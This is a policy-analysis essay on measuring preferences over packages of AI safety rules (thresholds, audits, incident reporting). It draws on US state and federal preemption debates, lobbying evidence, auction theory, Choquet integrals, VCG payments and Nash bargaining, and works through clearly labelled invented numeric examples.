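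For *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias interviewed 65 experts and officials and then ran a survey experiment with 1,310 people. Participants across the two parts included policymakers, tech regulators, lobbyists, academics and members of the public in the EU and the United States. Each person in the experiment read about disinformation, job losses or harm to children online. Reading about disinformation or child safety affected conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than liberals', perhaps because liberals already supported regulation more strongly. This is useful evidence about how to present a rule, but the results are pooled, so they can't show whether regulators and the companies they regulate would accept different burdens.

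### Laws that follow existing practice

The actions of companies and officials can be better evidence of their preferences than what they say when asked, because acting requires them to give something up. A company that voluntarily publishes a safety framework must think the benefits, including a better reputation, outweigh the burden, but its decision doesn't show by how much.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares company practices with state and EU rules up to June 2026, finds that American states have passed modest laws that mirror what the industry already does, while the most demanding bills have failed. Such a law adds little work for a company that already publishes a framework. If the company still opposes the law, it must object to something else, such as the penalties, losing the freedom to stop publishing, or the chance that legislators will make the law stricter.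 A survey about the work of publishing frameworks would miss these objections.

The details of state laws also seem to reveal what legislators value. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours. New York's legislators may care more about early warning, but comparing the deadlines alone could be misleading. The chart also lists California's whistleblower protections as a difference between the laws, and a state that expects employees to raise the alarm may be able to accept slower reports from companies.

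Lobbying gives a rough lower limit on a burden. If a company spends an amount L to lower the probability of a rule by Δp, and the rule would cost it B, then the spending makes sense only if Δp × B is at least L, so

B ≥ L ÷ Δp.

*A Preemption Deal Worth Making* (Leicht) describes Leading the Future, a political fund that the venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched with $100 million. Leicht expects it to target advocates of AI safety rules. If its backers thought the money would make strict rules 10 percentage points less likely, they must have expected those rules to cost them at least $1 billion. If they expected a 50-point reduction, the minimum is $200 million. Nobody outside the fund knows which figure they had in mind. The fund also opposes a range of rules, so no part of the $100 million can be attributed to a single measure such as audits or incident reports.

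Officials also lobby one another. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue them. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. By June the administration was offering Congress its support for laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and age verification in exchange for blocking state AI laws, according to Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026). The administration may have objected less to Utah's measures than to a state adopting them.

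### Trading state laws for federal rules

Several American proposals would exchange *preemption*, the overriding of state laws by a federal one, for federal safety rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht later proposed a broader override of state AI laws in return for narrow but strong federal rules on the most advanced models. He thought safety advocates would want more than a federal copy of California's law, perhaps at least light testing before release.

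In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft drew on the laws of California and New York and a similar Illinois bill. Only the Illinois bill requires third-party audits, so federal audits would have been a gain for safety groups in most of the country. But two of the draft's three sections on these subjects would have expired after three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups all criticised the draft, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the pause on state regulation.

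The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, and would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" in those areas. On 19 November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a new outline with *floor preemption*, which would let states keep laws that protect people more than federal law does. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

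An invented example shows what such a deal would reveal. The numbers are on each side's own scale.

| Outcome | Burden on developers | Value to safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| State laws only | 6 | 4 |
| Federal rules, no additional state laws | 5 | 6 |
| Federal rules, stricter state laws allowed | 8 | 8 |

Both sides prefer the second outcome to the first, so they could agree on it. An observer would learn from their agreement that developers find the federal rules less burdensome than the state laws and that safety groups value them more, but not by how much. Developers would have accepted any federal burden below 6, perhaps with stricter audits, and safety groups would have accepted any value above 4.

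The deal also depends on what each side expects if it refuses. Suppose the safety groups expect to get the third outcome by waiting with probability p, and otherwise expect state laws to remain as they are. Waiting is then worth 8p + 4(1 − p) to them, which exceeds the deal's value of 6 when p is above one half. They might put p at 30% before an election and accept the deal, then put it at 70% afterwards and reject it, without any change in their values. Trahan's rewrite after the election fits this pattern, although she may also have changed her mind about state laws. Experts' expectations differ too. The RAND panel of early 2025 thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for five to ten years, and people who believed that would have settled for less.

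State and federal rules are partial substitutes in this example. Safety groups value state rules at 4, federal rules at 6, and both together at 8, an interaction of −2. The burdens also overlap, at 6 for state rules, 5 for federal rules, and 8 rather than 11 for both. But a deal for the second outcome compares it only with state laws alone, so the observer never sees the value of having both.

A signed deal would also not show which of its measures mattered. In November, Broadband Breakfast asked what the industry would trade for preemption, such as audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protections, and no public offer has settled this. On 1 December, Matt Schruers, president of the computer industry association, said that what matters is whether there is "a harmonized national approach". Representative Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected to the length of the freeze, saying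 "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Neither said what trade he would accept. A researcher could ask them about specific terms, for example whether Fiefia would accept a one-year freeze in return for national audits.

The best evidence would be a record of the offers each side turned down, especially where two offers differed by a single measure. Leicht explains why negotiators would keep such a record private. A safety group that is open to a deal may lose its allies' trust if the talks fail, and the other side may take its openness for desperation. He suggests that groups on both sides could voice mild reservations in public while letting congressional offices know they won't fight the bill.

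## Methods that ask about whole packages

Researchers can ask people directly to judge whole packages of terms. Negotiators make such judgements when they reject one set of terms and accept another, but they rarely publish the offers they refused. Researchers' methods come mostly from decision analysis, which helps people choose between complicated options, and from the theory of auctions that sell many items at once.

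The earlier invented example of a regulator and a developer considering thresholds and audits shows what questions about whole packages can add. Suppose incident reporting is now also an option. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Package | Value to the regulator | Burden on the developer | Value minus burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (T) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Audits (A) | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Reporting (R) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
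| T and A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| T and R | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| A and R | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| T, A and R | 12 | 6 | 6 |

An official who scored each measure separately would find that only reporting is worth its burden and adopt it alone, for a net gain of 3. If she compared packages, she would adopt all three measures, for a net gain of 6.

Considering the measures one after another doesn't solve the problem, even if she allows for those already in force. Once reporting is in place, thresholds alone would add 1 to the value and 2 to the burden, and audits alone would add 2 and 4, so she would reject each in turn. Adding both at once would bring 8 in value for 5 in burden. A parliament that votes on one amendment at a time can reject a worthwhile package in the same way.

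### Values for pairs

The simplest model that allows for interactions gives every measure its own value and every pair an adjustment:

v(S) = the sum of v(i) over the measures in S + the sum of I(i, j) over the pairs in S,

where I(i, j) is the interaction between measures i and j. For the regulator, the interaction is 6 for thresholds and audits, 0 for thresholds and reporting, and −1 for audits and reporting. The model reproduces her values for single measures and pairs exactly. For all three together it predicts 1 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 0 − 1 = 13, but she values them at 12.

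The error of 1 comes from an interaction among all three. Audits and reporting overlap by 1 without thresholds and by 2 with them, perhaps because either one would reveal that an AI model had crossed a threshold. The same predictive model gets the developer's burden right, at 6, so it overestimates the net gain as 7 instead of 6, but it still selects the right package.

Students at the Wharton School, an American business school, have used a questionnaire of this kind to choose courses. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Agents “Report Their Types”?*, tested it on 132 students before the school adopted it. Each student could give any of 25 courses a value from 1 to 100 and enter a positive or negative adjustment for any pair. For example, a student who wanted only one of two accounting courses could enter a negative adjustment for the pair. A computer then worked out the value of every possible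 timetable.

*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) reports that students entered an average of 1.08 adjustments out of 300 possible pairs, and the median student entered none. Either most students' preferences were nearly additive or they found it too hard to think of interactions, and blank entries don't show which. AI experts given a blank grid of 351 pairs would probably leave most of it empty too. It is better to ask them about particular pairs and let them answer "no interaction".

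### Measures that come in degrees

The pairwise model treats each measure as either present or absent, but an audit can be shallow or thorough. A weighted average of strictness scores allows for degrees, but it fails when people care about balance. *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2010) gives an example that is easy to adapt to safety rules. A regulator scores the strictness of each measure from 0 to 1. She is indifferent between full audits with no thresholds and full thresholds with no audits, but she prefers a package with both at 0.4 to either. Her indifference means the two measures must have the same weight, w. The package she prefers then scores 0.8w and the other two score w, so no weighted average can match her preferences.

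The *Choquet integral*, which Grabisch and Labreuche review, can match them. If interactions are limited to pairs, its formula is

C = the sum of φ(i) × f(i) − ½ × the sum of I(i, j) × |f(i) − f(j)|.

Here f(i) is the score of measure i, from 0 (useless) to 1 (fully satisfactory), and φ(i) is the measure's overall importance, which is its own value plus half of each of its interactions. With the regulator's values for single measures and pairs, φ is 4 for thresholds, 5.5 for audits and 3.5 for reporting, so

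C = 4f(T) + 5.5f(A) + 3.5f(R) − 3|f(T) − f(A)| + 0.5|f(A) − f(R)|.

If every score is 0 or 1, this gives the same values as the pairwise model. For instance, thresholds alone are worth 4 − 3 = 1.

The formula is useful for scores in between. With no reporting, a package with thresholds and audits both at half strength is worth 5. Raising only the thresholds to full strength increases the value to 5.5, raising only the audits increases it to 6.5, and raising both increases it to 10. Strict thresholds therefore add little unless the audits are strict too. For substitutes, the sign of the last term is reversed, so a high score on one makes up for a low score on the other.

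The same formula can be written with minimums and maximums:

C = f(T) + 2f(A) + 3f(R) + 6 × min(f(T), f(A)) + max(f(A), f(R)).

*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026), which uses the formula to classify images, explains that a minimum represents complements because it is large only when both scores are, while a maximum represents substitutes. The coefficients add up to 13, and thresholds and audits working together account for 6 of that total, so an official can see that this pair supplies almost half of the full package's predicted value.

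These comparisons make sense only if a score of 0.5 for audits is as satisfactory as a score of 0.5 for thresholds. Grabisch and Labreuche therefore fix two levels for each measure, one that the person finds completely unsatisfactory and one that she finds fully satisfactory. The numbers may also depend on how they are estimated. In one approach, people rank some realistic packages and a computer searches for values that produce the same ranking. Usually many sets of values do. One program chooses the set that separates the ranked packages most clearly, and another chooses the set that treats the measures most equally, so they can estimate different interactions from the same answers.

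### Bids on packages

In a *combinatorial auction*, bidders can bid for bundles of items as well as single ones. Governments have sold radio spectrum this way, because a licence for one region may be worth more to a phone company that also holds the neighbouring one. The bidder lists some bundles with a price for each. In an XOR bid, a format described in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* (Blumrosen and Nisan, 2005), any unlisted bundle is valued at the price of the highest-priced listed bundle it contains.

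Suppose the regulator bids 4 for reporting, 10 for thresholds with audits, and 12 for all three measures. Audits with reporting would then count as worth 4, although she values the pair at 6, because reporting is the only package she bid on that the pair contains. The three bids are still enough to select the right package. After subtracting the developer's burdens, their net gains are 3, 5 and 6, so all three measures are selected.

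Bundle bids work well when a few combinations matter a lot, but they are cumbersome when measures are unrelated. A citizen with additive values for Australia's six duties could express them in six numbers. An XOR bid would need 63, one for each package, because she values every package more than any smaller package inside it.

A citizens' assembly could use a short list of this kind. The residents of Snohomish County wrote one set of recommendations, but they could have written three packages of different sizes and stated the most the county should spend on each. A council that could afford only the middle package would then know which recommendations to keep together.

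### Value questions and demand questions

A *value question* asks what a particular package is worth. A *demand question* gives a price for each measure and asks which package the person would choose. If thresholds cost 2, audits 4 and reporting 1, the regulator would choose all three, because together they are worth 12 to her and cost 7, and the gain of 5 is more than she would get from any other package.

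Her choice compares the full package with seven alternatives, including no measures at all. From it, an interviewer learns that the full package is worth at least 7 to her, and at least 6 more than reporting alone. A value question would have shown that the package is worth exactly 12 to her, but nothing about the other packages.

Blumrosen and Nisan proved that a modest number of demand questions can always replace a value question, while replacing one demand question may take an enormous number of value questions. Suppose a citizen values any one of the six duties at $2, any two at $4, any three at $6, and any larger package at $7, but has one favourite trio that she also values at $7. Only a value question about that trio reveals it, so an interviewer might have to ask about 19 of the 20 possible trios. One demand question with each duty priced at $1 finds it, because the favourite trio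 leaves her $4 better off and every other package leaves her at most $3 better off. With 27 measures and a favourite set of 13, there would be about 20 million sets to try.

The proof counts questions without accounting for how hard each one is to answer. To answer a demand question about six duties perfectly, a respondent would have to compare 64 packages, and most people would look at only a few. Choosing between two packages is much easier. Budish and Kessler trusted such choices enough to use them to check students' answers to the longer questionnaire.

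Separate prices also leave out any overlap between burdens. Thresholds and audits together place a burden of 5 on the developer, not 6, so an accurate demand question would have to list a price for each package. Demand questions can also be inefficient. *Exponential communication inefficiency of demand queries* describes cases where two parties could find the best division of items in a short exchange, but demand questions would need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of items.

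### The limit on what anyone can ask

Better questions can't remove the difficulty altogether. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, studied how to divide L items among two or more parties with any preferences, as long as adding items never makes a package worse to them. They proved that a procedure guaranteed to find the most valuable division must convey at least as much information as one party's values for all 2^L − 1 packages, which is more than a billion numbers for 30 items. The result holds even if everyone answers honestly and the questions depend on earlier answers.

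Choosing safety rules can be seen as a division of this kind. The regulator gets each measure the law imposes, and the developer keeps each measure the law leaves out and so avoids its burden. The reason for the limit is clearest in the extreme case where the burden of every package equals its value to the regulator, so every package has a net gain of zero. If the regulator valued one package slightly more, that package would be the best choice. A procedure that skipped any package could therefore miss the best one.

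Settling for a good answer instead of the best one doesn't help much. Nisan and Segal showed that, with two parties, guaranteeing even more than half the greatest possible total requires an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of items. If the items are never complements, so that each adds less as others accumulate, a simple procedure that assigns items one at a time always achieves at least half, although finding the best division is still exponentially hard.

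These are worst cases, and the limit matters mainly for long lists. A regulator could work out the value of all 63 packages of Australia's six duties in a few days of staff time, and a developer could work out the burdens just as quickly. For 27 measures, they would need to know something in advance about which interactions are possible.

### Asking fewer questions

*Combinatorial Auctions with K-Wise Dependent Valuations* (Conitzer, Sandholm and Santi, 2005) proves that people can report their preferences with a manageable amount of information if interactions occur only within small groups of items. It also proves that finding the best allocation can be very hard for a computer even when only pairs interact. That is a problem for auctions with hundreds of items, but a laptop can check all 134 million packages that can be made from 27 measures.

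The researcher can reduce the number of questions further by asking only about the interactions that engineers and lawyers suspect. With 27 measures and 20 suspected pairs, that makes 47 questions instead of 378. She should then ask about a few larger packages and compare the answers with the model's predictions. In the example, the model predicts 13 for the full package and the regulator answers 12, which is close enough for most purposes. If the regulator had answered 7, the researcher would need to look for an interaction that the experts had missed.

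#### Grouping measures

Sorting measures into groups, like the nine groups of three, can also work on a public ballot. *A Mechanism for Participatory Budgeting With Funding Constraints and Project Interactions* (Goyal, Sarmasarkar and Goel, 2023) describes a ballot like this for *participatory budgeting*, in which residents vote on how a city should spend part of its money. In its example, a neighbourhood could get more streetlights, more police officers, or both. An ordinary ballot can't record that some residents think either would make the area safe, while others think one without the other would be a waste.

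On the proposed ballot, a voter divides the budget among groups of projects, ticks the projects she likes in each group, and says whether the ticked projects are complements. If she says they are, she counts as benefiting only if the city funds all of them. Otherwise, her benefit rises with spending on them until it reaches the amount she gave the group.

A legislature could use weeks of delay to new models instead of money. Suppose thresholds delay a model by two weeks and audits by four. A citizen who allows six weeks for the pair and calls them complements scores 6 if both become law and 0 if only one does. Another citizen, who allows four weeks and says they are not complements, scores 2 for thresholds, 4 for audits and 4 for both, because to her they are partly substitutes.

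The ballot measures benefit in units of burden, so it can't record that a citizen would accept ten weeks for something that takes six. Each group also gets only one yes-or-no answer, so with all three measures in one group, the regulator couldn't report that thresholds and audits are complements while audits and reporting overlap. Whoever draws the groups decides which interactions anyone can report. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that most models assume projects don't interact. It also describes work on combining groupings that voters propose, which could stop a legislature's staff from separating two measures that the public sees as connected.

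#### Choosing the next question

An interviewer can also use earlier answers to decide what to ask next. *Efficient Preference Elicitation in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Many Participants* (2024) sets out the general procedure. The interviewer starts with what she already knows and checks whether it is enough to make a choice. If not, she asks some questions, updates her information and checks again.

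Suppose she knows the developer's burdens, and that an extra measure never makes a package worth less to the regulator.

1. She asks about all three measures together. The answer is 12, a net gain of 6.
2. She asks about thresholds and audits, and the answer is 10, a net gain of 5.
3. She asks about thresholds and reporting, and the answer is 5, a net gain of 2.
4. She asks about audits and reporting, and the answer is 6, a net gain of 1.

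She has now found the best package without asking about any single measure, so she can stop. Thresholds and reporting together are worth 5, so reporting alone is worth at most 5 and its net gain is at most 4. By the same reasoning, the net gain is at most 3 for thresholds alone and 2 for audits alone.

The savings can be much greater with longer lists. Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, found that the share of all package values that an adaptive auctioneer had to collect shrank towards zero as the number of items grew. This is consistent with Nisan and Segal's limit, because even a tiny share of a billion values can still be far too many to collect.

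Adaptive questions can also be choices between two packages. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) discusses how to pick the pair. Neither option should be better in every respect, and each possible answer should reduce the remaining uncertainty by a similar amount. The respondent should also be about equally likely to choose either option, because a question with a predictable answer wastes their time. Some methods also allow for a few mistaken answers, so that a single mistake doesn't rule out a person's true preferences.

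Soumalias and colleagues added such questions to Wharton's course questionnaire. A program learns from each student's entries and picks two timetables, the student chooses between them, and the program updates before picking the next pair. In simulations based on data from Budish and Kessler's experiment, ten questions per student raised the average student's utility by 7% to 11% and the worst-off student's by 17% to 29%. The method is promising for AI experts, who may overlook an interaction between measures on a form but notice it when choosing between two packages. It is riskier with lobbyists, who could learn which answers make the interviewer drop a package.

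### Payments that reward honesty

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* rule, which bears the names of three economists, extends the idea behind the honest-bid auction to a decision that affects several parties.

1. Each party reports what every package is worth to it, with burdens counting as negative amounts.
2. The government adopts the package with the highest total.
3. Each party pays for the loss that its report causes the others. This is the most that the others could have had without it, minus what they get from the package adopted.

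If the developer reports its burdens honestly, the government adopts all three measures. The regulator gets 12, the same as she would without the developer's report, so the developer pays nothing and bears a burden of 6. If the developer instead exaggerates the burdens of thresholds and audits until the government adopts only reporting, its burden falls to 1. But the regulator then gets 4 instead of 12, so the developer pays 8. Its total cost is 9, which is 3 more than if it had been honest.

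In theory, the rule would solve the problem of exaggerated costs, but it fits regulation poorly because the government would in effect be offering to exempt the developer from thresholds and audits for $8 million. Voters would probably call that selling exemptions from safety law, and the richest companies could most easily afford them.

The regulator would also owe 6, because the developer would bear no burden without her report. But she would pay from public funds. Budish and Kessler describe a similar weakness in Wharton's old course auction, where students bid with points. A losing bidder in a money auction can spend the money on something else, but a student who lost was left with points that might be useless after graduation. Honest bidding was therefore no longer the best strategy. Similarly, an agency that has to return unspent money at the end of the year has little reason to bid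 carefully.

Developers could also defeat the rule by coordinating their claims. Suppose a measure is worth 10 to the regulator and would cost two developers 4 each, so the government should adopt it. If both claim a burden of 20, the government rejects it, and neither pays anything because the other's claim alone would have blocked the measure. With only a handful of frontier companies, this would be easy to arrange and hard to prove.

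Paying developers instead of charging them can leave taxpayers to cover a shortfall. To keep the developer in the example honest and guarantee that it never loses by taking part, the government would have to pay it the full 12 that the rules are worth to the regulator. The regulator would pay only 6, so taxpayers would have to pay the other 6. The rule also requires every party to report a value for every package, and Nisan and Segal say this makes full reporting impractical for long lists.

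### Comparing the regulator with the developer

Nisan and Segal point out that choosing the highest total depends on the parties being able to compensate one another with money. The regulator's 12 and the developer's 6 are both in millions of dollars, so the party that gains could in principle pay the one that loses.

If the regulator's figures were utilities from a survey, halving them all would leave her preferences unchanged. But the full package would now be worth 6 to her against a burden of 6, a net gain of zero, and reporting alone, worth 2 against a burden of 1, would become the best choice. The recommendation would change from three measures to one only because the utilities had been rescaled.

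One common remedy is to rescale each party's answers so that its worst package scores 0 and its best scores 1. The full package then scores 1 for the regulator and 0 for the developer, a total of 1. Reporting alone scores about 0.33 and 0.83, a total of about 1.17, and wins. Rescaling treats the regulator's range, from no rules to all three, as equal in importance to the developer's, although it is twice as large in dollars. Adding an extreme option to the list, such as a ban, would also change everyone's scores. Measuring preferences in dollars avoids that arbitrariness but favors people with more money, who can offer more for the same protection.

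*Bargaining solutions* don't need a common scale because they compare each party's gains only with that party's other possible gains. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. Suppose that without a federal law, a patchwork of state laws would be worth 4 to the regulator and impose a burden of 8 on the developer, and that a federal package would replace all of those laws.

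| Federal package | Regulator's gain | Developer's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| T and R | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A and R | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| T and A | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| T, A and R | 8 | 2 | 16 |

Thresholds alone or audits alone would leave the regulator worse off than the state laws. Nash's rule selects the package with the highest product of gains, which is thresholds and audits together, while the full package has the highest sum of gains (10). Halving the regulator's scale halves every product, so thresholds and audits still win, by 9 to 8. Kalai and Smorodinsky's 1975 rule compares each party's share of the largest gain it could hope for, and these shares don't depend on units either. No package here gives the parties equal shares, but thresholds and audits come closest, in the sense that the smaller share is larger than under any other package.

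Nash's rule needs more than a ranking because the products depend on the size of each party's gains. As in the trade of state laws for federal rules, the choice also depends on what happens if the talks fail. If stricter state laws became worth 8 to the regulator, with the same burden as before, the products would be 6 for thresholds and audits and 8 for the full package, so the rule would select the full package. The products include only the gains of parties to the deal. Including the public would multiply each product by a third number, the public's gain. Researchers could get that number only by asking citizens about the same packages and the state laws that would otherwise apply.
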